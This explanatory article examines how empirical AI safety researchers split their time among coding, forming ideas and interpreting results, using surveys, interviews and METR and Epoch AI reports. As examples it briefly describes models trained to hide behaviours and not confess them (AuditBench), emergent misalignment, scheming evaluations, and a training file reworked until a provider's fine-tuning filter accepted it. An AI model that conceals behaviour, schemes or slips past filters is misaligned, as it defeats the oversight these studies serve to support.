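# How Empirical AI Safety Researchers Divide Their Time Between Engineering, Ideas and Interpreting Results

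## What does an empirical safety researcher do, and which parts count as engineering?

Empirical AI safety researchers use experiments on models, rather than mathematical or conceptual argument, to work on making AI systems safe. They follow different research agendas. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, while evaluation researchers measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) adds several more agendas, including scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check), adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attack) and "model organisms" (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour).

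Work on any of these agendas mixes three activities. Engineering means writing, debugging and optimising code, building datasets, and setting up and monitoring runs. Ideation means choosing problems, forming hypotheses and deciding which experiment to run next. Interpretation means reading outputs, plots and transcripts and judging what a result shows; it is part of every agenda and is distinct from interpretability. The proportions now matter in practice because the leading AI companies want to automate their own research and, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, many of their recent products are aimed at software engineering. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and fixes code over many steps with little supervision, will change a job that is mostly coding much more than one that is mostly judgement.

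### One project, from question to next experiment

In an alignment audit, an investigator tries to find bad behavior that a language model picked up in training and does not reveal when asked. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made models with hidden behaviors they already knew, because they needed such models to compare auditing tools.

The team chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, an open model called Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to show one behaviour at a time. They had to build the training data. In one version, another AI model acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and the team mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would act normally most of the time. In the other, they generated 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in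 which the behaviour had appeared.

Next they checked that the training had worked. An automated pipeline generated 50 scenarios per model, a second AI model scored each reply from 0 to 10, and the team counted the share of replies that scored 5 or more. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. But when asked directly, the models often described their hidden behaviour, which the team called confessing. This made them poor stand-ins for a model that might conceal something.

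So the team had to write more code for a second pipeline, which extracted confessions. One AI model picked out the attempts that succeeded, and another rewrote those answers to remove the confession. The team then trained the models on the rewritten answers. The confession rate on 50 new prompts fell sharply, and it fell further when the training also penalised the original confessions. The team made 56 models in all, using two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training against confession.

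The team could now start the audits, in which an AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,600 audits. That was too many to repeat for every design idea, so the team had developed its tools on 12 of the models using a simpler test of whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. In the full audits, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to three causes: the investigator used a tool too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Each cause suggests a next experiment. These failures also show a weakness in the simpler test, since a tool could pass it and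 still fail in a real audit.

### Epoch AI's six areas of work

Owen (2024) describes this cycle more fully in *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each and sorted their accounts of their work into six areas. The interviewees worked on AI in general, including interpretability, so the areas describe safety research only to the extent that it resembles AI research in general. The work on AuditBench fits the six areas well.

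| Area | What Owen puts there | Example from AuditBench | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a direction; planning particular experiments | Deciding to train the models against confession | Ideation |
| Designing experiments | Writing code and building datasets; making a system faster or larger; debugging | Generating 40,000 documents; building the confession pipeline | Engineering |
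| Running experiments | Allocating compute, submitting jobs, watching for failures | Training 56 models; launching the audits | Engineering |
| Analysing results | Judging whether results support a hypothesis; reading examples; working out causes | Asking why good tools gave no help | Interpretation |
| Communication | Talking and messaging; writing papers and documentation | Writing the paper | None of the three |
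| Studying other work | Reading papers and codebases; attending talks | Borrowing auditing techniques from earlier studies | None of the three |

The second row's heading, "Designing experiments", makes time spent debugging look like time spent planning. Owen uses the term to mean turning a plan into a working implementation, which includes prototype engineering, performance engineering and debugging. Planning which experiment would separate two hypotheses belongs in the row above.

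Chan and colleagues follow Owen's scheme in listing writing and debugging code under designing experiments. Shorter descriptions can omit the code altogether. In August 2026, Anthropic described human alignment research on its Alignment Science Blog as a slow cycle with three steps: someone suggests a method, tries it in an experiment, and then tests whether the improvement carries over to new situations. This description doesn't mention writing the software needed to run the experiment.

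### The longer list of 2026

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) gives a finer breakdown. It is named after O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. The O*NET entry closest to an AI researcher begins with a vague task, analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's replacement lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's glossary entry *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

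Build is now separate from Design, which helps with the question of hours because coding is no longer hidden under a design heading. Run is also divided more finely. Owen's account of monitoring groups faults in the computing cluster with faults in the experiment, while Epoch AI has separate subcategories for watching runs and restoring them when they go wrong, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping models available to the public. The last applies to a company with customers, and few safety researchers would do that work. Studying other work no longer has its own category.

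The authors themselves rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing. A 2 means it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything, a 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request under supervision, and a 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The authors call the ratings a subjective first attempt.

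None of this shows how many hours each task takes. The task list splits a task wherever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. That is sensible for forecasting but useless for time accounting, because a ten-minute task and a three-week task each get one line. The ratings also don't show how much a person gains from AI, since a task rated 4 may still take an afternoon of supervision. Measuring that gain would require either the speed gain (how many times longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) or the value gain (how many times more valuable a person's output is with AI than without it).

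### Bug or finding?

Better headings help only up to a point, because some work belongs under two of them at once. Owen describes the research cycle as recursive. A researcher building an experiment meets a bug or an unexpected result, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and devises a smaller experiment within the original one to test it. Researchers often do not know at that point whether they are looking at a bug or a real result. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an AI agent to try a method from a paper, getting back a report of failure, and not knowing whether the method did not work or the agent had made a mistake. Another described the worst case, in which the numbers are wrong but no error message appears.

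The discovery of emergent misalignment shows how closely the two can be connected. Jan Betley's *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how it began with a failed experiment from a backlog. The team had wanted to train a model to write insecure code and then see whether it could report that it did so, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service had rejected the training file. Betley cleaned up the data until the file passed, trained the model and, while trying it out, asked how aligned it was with human values. It rated itself much lower than the original model did. A colleague suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. Then they asked for its "three thoughts about humans and AIs", and after some attempts it gave a plainly misaligned answer. Training on insecure code had changed its behaviour on subjects unrelated to code.

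Cleaning a data file, which looks like pure engineering, helped determine whether the team would see the effect at all. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak, and Betley thinks the team would quite likely have missed it. The strange answer also needed more testing before it counted as a finding. Even the final wording of that question draws a misaligned reply only about 5% of the time, and the training might just have worn away the model's refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, therefore compared the model with others fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Setting up this comparison was engineering done only to interpret the result. The models trained to comply did so but did not show the same broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests and misbehaved elsewhere.

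Checking can also leave a researcher without a positive finding. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. The largest effect came from five samples per condition, was not statistically significant and did not reproduce. The researchers also found a bug in the code that detected scheming, and after they fixed it, no statistically significant scheming behaviour remained. Fixing the detector was debugging, but it was also part of learning what the experiment had shown.

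Researchers classify this work differently. Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), written mainly for interpretability researchers, puts checking for bugs under testing hypotheses, alongside looking for alternative explanations, and treats telling an interesting anomaly from a boring one as a matter of research taste. One of Owen's interviewees put debugging at about 70% of coding time, but only if debugging includes everything after the code first fails. Writing up also overlaps with running experiments. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for a paper, partly because drafting it reveals experiments that still need to be run.

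### One day, counted twice

The invented day below, on a project like AuditBench, shows how much the choice of rule matters. It follows the loop that Perez recommends, in which the researcher runs an experiment overnight, reads the results in the morning, chooses the next experiment, builds it and launches it before leaving. The last two columns show the hours that count as engineering under two rules. The first rule goes by activity and counts any work on code, data or runs. The second goes by purpose and counts such work only when it builds or repairs something the researcher has already decided on, not when it is done to find out what a result means or what to ask next.

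| Time | Work | Hours | By activity | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads overnight results; the confession rate is exactly zero, which looks odd | 0.75 | – | – |
| 9:45 | Compares transcripts with the scoring code's verdicts; finds that the code cut answers short | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| 11:15 | Fixes the scoring code and scores the answers again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11:45 | Reads the corrected results | 0.5 | – | – |
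| 13:00 | Discusses the next experiment with a colleague | 0.5 | – | – |
| 13:30 | Drafts test prompts, trying each on the model to see what it brings out | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 14:30 | Writes the code for the next training run | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16:30 | Launches the run and checks that it has started properly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 17:00 | Makes plots and posts an update for the team | 0.75 | – | – |
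| | **Total** | **8.0** | **5.5** | **3.0** |

Engineering takes up 69% of the day if the hours are classified by activity and 38% if they are classified by purpose. Both rules are reasonable. The difference comes entirely from the two and a half hours spent looking for the cause of the zero and preparing the test prompts, which are both a dataset and a way of working out what to ask. Under Owen's headings, five of the eight hours would count as "designing experiments". Even the time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues propose would need a rule for classifying such hours before its totals meant anything.

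The table also leaves out the night because it records only attention time, the hours in which a researcher is actively working on a task. Elapsed time runs from the start of a task to its end, including waiting. Training the next model takes two and a half hours of attention, but eighteen and a half hours elapse between the start of the task at 14:30 and the results being ready at 9:00 the next morning. A researcher who says that training "takes a day" and one who says it "takes a couple of hours" may be describing the same run. Elapsed times also cannot be added up into a working week, because one person can have several experiments running while writing the code for another.

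## What have researchers said about how their hours are split?

Most of the numbers come from two small studies. In March 2022 a team from AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, surveyed alignment researchers because it wanted to build AI tools for them. *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022) reported the answers that December. The second study is a set of eight interviews that Owen published for Epoch AI in August 2024. Ten AI safety researchers also described their working days in interviews from about 2022. None of the three groups is a random sample, but only these ten researchers are identified by name and job.

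### Coding and debugging

The survey team received 22 responses. It asked people which tasks they considered part of their workflow and "how do you allocate your time among them?" Respondents answered in their own words. Some questions were optional, so fewer than 22 people may have answered this one.

One interpretability researcher put coding and debugging at 70–75% of "my interpretability time", which may be a smaller share of their working week. If they spent four days of a five-day week on interpretability, coding and debugging for it would take up 56–60% of the week.

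Another respondent, who did empirical research on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, reported spending 50% of their time programming experiments, 20% reading papers and posts, and 15% developing and writing about ideas. The respondent didn't account for the remaining 15%, and said the timings "probably vary wildly" with the work of a given week or month.

An interpretability respondent said one reason coding takes so long for someone working alone is that you have to relearn any part of the code you haven't touched for a while. In a group, somebody has usually worked on that part recently, so this relearning is needed less often. The respondent thought that this made a codebase more than N times easier to handle with N collaborators. If so, the percentage of time a solo researcher spends coding will be higher than the percentage for people on teams, at least where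 the team uses the time it saves for something else.

Alex Turner's account comes closest to an hourly breakdown. Turner, who had moved from mathematical theory to empirical work and mentoring, described an empirical research day as about six hours of coding, one of reading, and one or two of conversation, which puts coding at 67–75% of the day. Turner also had theory days, split fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking, and occasionally spent days or weeks writing up results. If one working day in four went on theory or writing, coding would drop to 50–56% of the month.

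All eight people Owen interviewed described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, which seems to be stronger evidence for a high share, but most of them were not safety researchers. Owen looked for people who had improved how models are trained or run, enhanced models after training, or helped to build large ones. One of the eight evaluated finished models, and four others had interpretability among their fields.

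Owen's interview guide also had no question about the share of hours. Each interview began with a request to "walk through a typical day of your work", and Owen allowed 10 to 20 minutes for this and a more detailed description of the main tasks. The percentages came up later, when Owen showed interviewees two tests for AI agents and asked what it would mean for their work if an agent could do such tasks.

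In the first test, an agent has to replace a language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to others in the text) with sparse attention, a version that needs less computation, then fine-tune the model and measure its performance. Owen used this as an example of the broader task of carrying out a well-defined experiment and reporting the results. The guide's question was how much of the person's time AI could save "if AI could automate tasks like this".

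The interviewee Owen labels P4 answered that "60% of my time would be automated". This is an estimate of time saved, which could be higher or lower than the share of time P4 spends on engineering. It covers launching the experiment and reporting what happened as well as writing the code, but it may leave out engineering that nobody could hand over as a well-defined experiment, such as tracking down a fault in a computing cluster. The test also happened to closely resemble P4's own job, since P4 had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention.

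P8 answered the same question with "hours or days in a multi-month project". Three days would be under 5% of a three-month project, which has about 65 working days. P8 thought the implementation in the test was too simple to represent the work, and argued that in new research, writing the code yourself and keeping track of the decisions is part of doing the research well. These reasons suggest that even someone who codes all day could give P8's answer, so the gap between it and P4's 60% may not reflect a disagreement about how much of research is engineering.

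Owen counts five people as broadly agreeing with P4 and three as broadly agreeing with P8. The five expected a large saving, but not all of them estimated 60%.

In the second test, a debugging task, the agent had to fix an error that arises when several streams of operations run at once on a graphics chip. Six of the eight thought an agent that could do this would speed up AI research meaningfully, but most were reluctant to estimate how many hours it would save. The exception was P3, who put debugging, broadly defined, at 70% of coding time. That would be 35% of all working time for someone who codes for half the week, and about 53% for someone who codes for three quarters of it. P3's 70% is therefore not a higher estimate than P4's 60%, and the two cannot be averaged.

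### Safety researchers who code less

Some safety researchers who code spend much less of their day on it. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, spent about half the time with larger groups, in research discussions, project meetings and reading groups. Kumar spent the other half alone or with one close collaborator, on work that included coding, debugging, making figures, reading papers and books, and writing papers and presentations. So coding must have taken less than half of Kumar's time, and probably much less.

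Scott Emmons described an example day that started with reading, followed by a research meeting, email, the weekly lab meeting, "a few hours" of coding on an existing project and some administration. If "a few hours" means three hours of an eight-hour day, coding took up 38% of it. Emmons might have coded for longer on the other four workdays, which had no lab meeting.

By William Saunders's account, OpenAI held meetings on three days a week and tried to avoid them on the other two. Saunders usually had one or two on a meeting day, so perhaps three to six a week. Much of the remaining time went to engineering, some of it only distantly related to training models. When an experiment needed data from human contractors, Saunders decided how to collect it, built the interface they would use, and checked that they understood the task. When the data already existed, Saunders worked on improving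 performance by changing the algorithm and its settings.

Jan Leike's description is the furthest from Turner's. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with Leike, who was then a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team. Leike spent a lot of time reading papers, and otherwise sat in meetings, talked to researchers about their work, planned what to do next and discussed implementation with research engineers. He said that a researcher has to be able to code but doesn't "necessarily end up coding so much". The engineering still took time, but DeepMind employed research engineers to build and adjust the models, which gave the scientists more time for conceptual questions.

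This division of labour explains why *AI safety technical research*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, describes empirical safety work as involving "lots of programming and ML engineering" but says research leads are likely to program less. Neither Leike's week nor Turner's coding days represent empirical research as a whole, because engineers and the people who set direction spend their time differently.

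### Why the survey's overall summary mentions so little coding

The survey's summary of all the answers seems to contradict the individual figures. According to jacquesthibs, respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. Coding is listed as an additional activity, along with whiteboarding and data analysis. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that alignment research involves little engineering.

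That is a reasonable description of many respondents, because the survey covered alignment research of every kind. Three of them described conceptual work, whose main product is an argument. One gave 45% of their time to writing and editing blog posts, and said much of this was working out ideas. Another gave 60% to thinking alone. A third gave 20% to "staring into space and letting ideas bubble up" and called it extremely important.

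The answers looked different once jacquesthibs divided them into two groups. The list for conceptual researchers begins with reading and commenting on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, followed by writing notes and summarising research. The list for programmers and interpretability researchers begins with coding and debugging, along with the comment that this "takes by far the most time".

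The whole-sample summary can hide the second group. In an invented example, if 6 of 22 respondents run experiments and spend 60% of their time coding, while the other 16 work on theory and spend 5% of their time coding, the average is 20%, which is wrong for all 22. The real proportions may have been different, but the average of any mixture like this depends mainly on who filled in the form.

The people who filled in the survey were probably more inclined to read and write than empirical researchers in general. About half communicated their research mainly on the Alignment Forum, and jacquesthibs wanted to involve more academics. The team's announcement, *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*, was also addressed to "established or prospective" researchers, and prospective researchers may well spend most of the week reading.

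The summaries are another problem. To save time, jacquesthibs had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, extract the key points from the open-ended answers. The lists for the two groups are ordered approximately by "most-to-least common use of time", which could refer to hours spent or to how many people mentioned an activity. These can differ a lot. Nearly every researcher reads, so reading could come first in a count of mentions even if nobody did it for more than an hour a day. For empirical work, the few individual answers with percentages are better evidence than either list.

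### Time for ideas

The reinforcement-learning researcher who gave 15% to ideas, the smallest of the three shares, called them "probably the highest impact". Six of the eight researchers Owen interviewed likewise emphasised that planning and creating hypotheses were extremely important, and P3 explained that choosing an uninteresting topic at the start determines how the rest of the project will go. Yet their descriptions suggested that this work was quick, and Owen's shorter web version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), has the heading "Hypotheses are fast, implementation is time-consuming".

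The evidence is weaker than the heading suggests. Owen could not say how long planning takes, because it overlaps with designing experiments and studying other people's work, and called it quick only to the extent that people set aside time for it. P1 said each research cycle starts with "a bunch of time" spent working out which problem is important and where there is room for progress, which doesn't sound especially quick.

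Ethan Perez, who had an academic advisor at the time, divided a project into about a month of brainstorming, one to six months of implementation, and about a month for the final experiments and the paper. On that schedule, brainstorming takes between an eighth and a third of the project, and implementation takes between a third and three quarters.

These are elapsed months, and each phase contains more than one activity. During the brainstorming month, Perez read, took notes, talked to people and met the advisor weekly to discuss promising directions. During implementation, Perez still chose what to run next after every result and met the advisor weekly about direction. If those choices took an hour a day, the implementation phase of a long project would contain more ideation than many people would guess from its label. Over six months of 21 working days each, those choices would total 126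 hours, or about three working weeks.

Some researchers have little role in choosing their problems. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda describes the first stage as anything from a long search across several areas to "just being handed a problem by a mentor". A junior researcher who is handed a problem can truthfully report spending almost no time choosing it, because the mentor has already done that work. Counting only the juniors' hours would understate how much time went into the project's ideas.

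People also tend to get ideas while they are officially doing something else. The survey team asked when respondents got most of their insights. The most common answer was talking to others, followed by reading, writing, thinking and "disengaging", which included showers and walks. One respondent thought that insights usually came while digesting a conversation afterwards. Another said that discussing ideas was the most valuable thing they did, but they spent less than 2% of their time on it and lacked a network of people to talk to.

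So the 15% figure is probably low if ideation includes every decision about what to run next, and it comes from one person. Some ideas need code first, so simply moving hours from coding to ideation won't always help. Ondrej Bajgar, who kept the mornings free for a whiteboard, found that implementing an idea could reveal things that theory alone had not. Bajgar also thought of coding as a trap, because it can feel productive when it isn't achieving much, and a count of coding hours doesn't separate the useful kind from the unproductive kind.

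### Time for reading results

None of these people gave a percentage for interpretation. In the survey, the list for programmers and interpretability researchers includes "staring at plots of activations/weights" and analysing data, both below coding and debugging. Activations are the values a network computes as it processes an input, and weights are the values it learned in training. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, listed checking on experiments among the day's tasks, along with reading and drafting papers and writing and debugging code, but didn't say how long the checking took. Turner's breakdown of six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation has no separate entry for looking at results.

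Turner obviously looked at results. The most likely explanation is that people who run experiments do much of this while coding, a few minutes at a time, and report it all as coding. In Owen's interviews, P2 described work that a colleague might have called debugging: going through a model's scores on an evaluation, finding a subtask where it was right only half the time, and tracing most of the errors to one behaviour.

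The reinforcement-learning researcher attributed 85% of their time to programming, reading and ideas combined. That leaves at most 15% for analysis, though the 50% for programming probably included some analysis.

### Newer numbers that measure something else

Coding agents now produce detailed records of technical work, but some of the resulting numbers don't measure how researchers divide their time. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of sessions spent debugging in Claude Code, its coding agent, had fallen by nearly half over seven months. The data cover users in general, and they count sessions rather than hours. One session may need five minutes of a person's attention and another a whole afternoon. Debugging's share could also have fallen without people spending less time on it, if they had started to use the agent for more things. Anthropic did find a shift towards running code,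 analysing data and writing documents.

Anthropic also put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, half of a 40-hour week. But the figure again covers all kinds of users, and it isn't broken down by activity.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has records from people much closer to empirical safety research. In February 2026 its researcher Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff. She wanted to know whether transcripts could give an upper limit on how much agents raise productivity, not how the staff divide their time. Sorting the same transcripts by activity would still leave out any work done without the agent, such as a meeting about which experiment to run.

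In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez recall that Perez puts 70% weight on "getting ideas to work quickly" when describing what makes a strong collaborator. This older figure is a judgement about which skill matters most, but it could be misread as a share of working hours. Somebody who is very good at getting ideas to work quickly might spend fewer hours on engineering than a weaker colleague.

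### The figures side by side

The table collects the estimates that describe researchers' own time. Percentages for Turner come from dividing the hours Turner gave.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Share of what? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | 2022 | 70–75% coding and debugging | Time on interpretability | Open question, survey by jacquesthibs |
| Empirical reinforcement-learning researcher | 2022 | 50% programming, 20% reading, 15% ideas | Working time | Same survey |
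| Respondent doing conceptual work | 2022 | 45% writing and editing posts | Working time | Same survey |
| Another respondent doing conceptual work | 2022 | 60% thinking alone | Working time | Same survey |
| Alex Turner | About 2022 | 67–75% coding | An empirical research day | Interview about daily work |
| Ramana Kumar, DeepMind | About 2022 | Under 50% coding | Working time | Interview about daily work |
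| Scott Emmons | About 2022 | "A few hours" of coding | One example day | Interview about daily work |
| Ethan Perez | About 2022 | 1–6 months of implementation | A project of 3–8 months, elapsed time | Interview about daily work |
| P4, AI researcher | 2024 | 60% | Working time that an agent could save by running well-defined experiments | Interview by Owen |
| P8, AI researcher | 2024 | "Hours or days" | A project of several months, same question as P4 | Interview by Owen |
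| P3, AI researcher | 2024 | 70% debugging | Time spent coding | Interview by Owen |

These estimates suggest that, before coding agents, hands-on empirical researchers spent roughly half to three quarters of their working time on engineering. The lower end of the range is more secure than the top, because both estimates that reach 75% leave out some of the person's work. One covers only interpretability, and the other covers only days set aside for empirical research. The reinforcement-learning researcher's 50% has no such restriction. P4's 60% fits the range, but it measures time saved and comes from someone who was building attention mechanisms. Kumar and Emmons suggest that a researcher with many meetings or a wider mix of work could easily fall below half.

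The range is also based on the researchers' own labels, and most people call time at the keyboard coding even when they are looking for the cause of a strange result. Counting engineering by purpose would lower the range, perhaps by a lot, as it did in the invented day.

No representative figure exists. The range draws on estimates that three safety researchers (two anonymous survey respondents and Alex Turner) made from memory.

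## How far can these estimates be trusted, and what would measure the split better?

Three people are too few to establish an average, even if they remember their weeks perfectly. Suppose the share of time spent on engineering varies between researchers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that about two thirds of them fall within 20 points of the average. That assumption looks reasonable given estimates that run from under 40% to 75%. For a random sample of n people, the 95% confidence interval is then the sample average plus or minus t × 20/√n. The multiplier t, found in a standard statistical table, is close to 2 for large samples and higher for small ones.

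| Sample size | Example | t | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The safety researchers behind the range of half to three quarters | 4.30 | ±50 points |
| 8 | Owen's interviews | 2.36 | ±17 points |
| 22 | The 2022 survey | 2.08 | ±9 points |
| 100 | A larger study | 1.98 | ±4 points |

With three people, the interval covers nearly everything from 0 to 100%. The range is plausible because it fits what other researchers have said about the job, but it has almost no statistical support.

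The formula also assumes that every researcher was equally likely to be sampled, which was not true of the survey or the interviews. If half of all researchers spend 70% of their time coding and the other half spend 30%, the true average is 50%. But if the heavy coders are three times as likely to answer a survey about coding tools, they will make up three quarters of the replies, and the survey average will be 60%. With 100 replies the margin is about ±4 points, so the interval runs from 56% to 64% and misses the true average. More replies would narrow the interval but leave it centered on 60%.

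### A larger survey with impossible weeks

The largest recent survey to ask about working time, which METR ran between February and April 2026, was mainly meant to find out how much technical workers gain from AI tools. It had 349 respondents, including 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, and 48 founders and managers. These groups don't separate safety researchers from other respondents.

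METR found its respondents largely through GitHub (a code-sharing site), academic and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their professional networks. About 70% were paid, at an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. METR acknowledges that selection bias could be significant, particularly because people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about the subject more than most or have unusual views on it. A 2% response rate would also make it hard to survey safety researchers, because getting 100 replies would take 5,000 emails, and there may well be fewer than 5,000 people doing empirical safety research.

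METR asked respondents how they divide their working time between activities, but said it had not had the capacity to analyse the answers. No analysis of them appears on METR's list of research notes up to 30 November 2026 or in its *Updates* up to 5 November.

METR checked each survey response for signs of bad data, and by far the most common problem was a logically impossible division of working time. For each respondent, METR added up the lowest share of time that their answers allowed for each activity. Any total above 100% is impossible, but METR flagged a response only when the total reached 150%, and flagged it again at 300%. Someone who gave at least 40% to coding and at least 30% each to running experiments, reading results and meetings would total 130% and would not be flagged for this.

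Most people with impossible weeks also stayed in the sample. Each of the two flags added one point to a respondent's score, and METR removed only the 10 people, out of 359, who scored more than five. An impossible total could add at most two points, or four if the respondent had also given every activity the same share. Keeping them makes little difference to METR's results on productivity, which come from other questions, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the answers to work out how people spend their time.

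One likely cause is that people judged each activity separately. A researcher who debugs a script while a model trains, then reads the model's outputs to see whether the fix worked, could count the same hour as coding, running experiments and analysis. Scaling the answers down to total 100% doesn't fix this. If someone reports 60% coding, 50% analysis and 40% meetings, the total is 150%, and scaling would put coding at 40%. But if meetings did take 40% of the week and all the overlap was between coding and analysis, those two shared the remaining 60%, and coding could account for anything from 10% to 60% of the week.

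The older estimates may have the same error. Most of them can't be checked for it because they give a share for only one activity, so there is no total to check.

### What people misremember

People don't keep a running total of their minutes, so they estimate percentages by reconstructing a typical week from the parts they remember. A day lost to one bug is easier to remember than forty short looks at a plot, so researchers could overestimate the time they spend debugging and underestimate the time they spend interpreting results. Nearly all the percentages that researchers gave in 2022 and 2024 are multiples of five, which suggests that they were rough guesses.

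The best evidence on how badly software developers can misjudge their own time comes from METR's experiment of early 2025. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. That 40-point gap concerns AI's effect on how long tasks took, so it can't serve as a margin of error for the share of a week spent coding, which may be easier to judge. But the developers were experienced and were describing work they had just done, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

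METR saw a possible sign of this in its 2026 survey, where its own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they gave lower, more accurate estimates because they knew about the earlier result. They might also have overcorrected, or they might do different work.

A large sample partly cancels out random errors in people's estimates, but not errors they share. If researchers overstate their debugging time by ten percentage points on average because bugs are frustrating, a survey of a thousand of them will still give an estimate about ten points too high.

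Questionnaires can add their own errors. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks staff what percentage of their work involved AI tools 12 months earlier and offers bands such as 20–40% and 40–60%. A rise from 41% to 59% would not change which band someone ticks, but a rise from 39% to 41% would. Chan and colleagues point out that self-reports can also miss tasks AI has taken over, because researchers may stop thinking of them as part of their job and so not mention them when asked how much time AI saves.

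### Productivity figures do not reveal the split

Respondents to METR's survey had a median speed gain of 3x, meaning the tasks they now do would have taken three times as long without AI. Their median value gain was lower, at 1.4x to 2x depending on which of three questions METR used. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, an employer would need to replace them. The median speed gain also depends on how strictly METR filters out poor responses.

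The two gains differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on the website and AI makes no difference to the other 36. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours, so the speed gain is 3.9x. But the academic wouldn't have spent 120 hours on that website. If it is worth only a little more than what the academic would otherwise have done in those 4 hours, the value gain is barely above 1x.

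METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", meaning work that people do only because AI lets them do it with little effort. Kwa reports that METR's own examples include making a web page that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks and, once, redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check.

A note by METR (2026) gives a less extreme example. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests (proposed changes to code), and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer keeps the same schedule, the daily output is still four documents, but pull requests rise from four to eight.

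- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.33x.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed gain of 1.5x.
- The value gain is somewhere in between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, a gain of 1.41x.

METR also tries a version in which a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The three gains then spread much further apart, to 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. The value gain stays in the middle if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks to maximize value. METR warns that real people may do neither, and that the order could then change.

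In both versions the engineer spends half the day on code before AI and still does afterwards. So even a large speed gain is compatible with no change in how someone divides their time. The gain also doesn't show how much of the work AI speeds up. A 3x gain could mean that AI makes every hour three times as productive, that it makes half the hours five times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged, or that it makes a tenth of them 21 times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged.

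Counting code doesn't measure the split either. Kwa tried to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic produces, given that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. The calculation needed the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and Kwa used 50%, "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable". In the simplest model, the gain is 8 raised to the power of that share, or 2.8x. A random sample of eight people would leave the share uncertain between 33% and 67%, which puts the gain between 2.0x and 4.0x.

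The present split is even harder to infer. In Kwa's more general model, the same eightfold increase in code could come from researchers who have moved toward work AI does less well, and who now spend 17% of their time coding but write code about 23 times as fast. It could also come from researchers who have moved toward the coding that AI sped up, and who now spend 83% of their time on it and write code about five times as fast. Kwa notes that measuring time shares at Anthropic would narrow the range.

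### Software that classifies the screen

Chan and colleagues propose collecting that measurement automatically, an idea they call "AI-powered Toggl" after a time-tracking app. An AI system would classify whatever is on a researcher's screen, and the company would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity and track both over time.

The proposal has eight categories for research work: writing and debugging code, designing experiments and forming hypotheses, running and monitoring experiments, analysing results, reading papers, designing systems, meetings, and setting up tools and infrastructure. Three more categories cover work with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing what AI produces, and debugging AI behaviour or outputs. According to the proposal, a shift of hours from the first group to the second would be strong evidence that AI was automating research.

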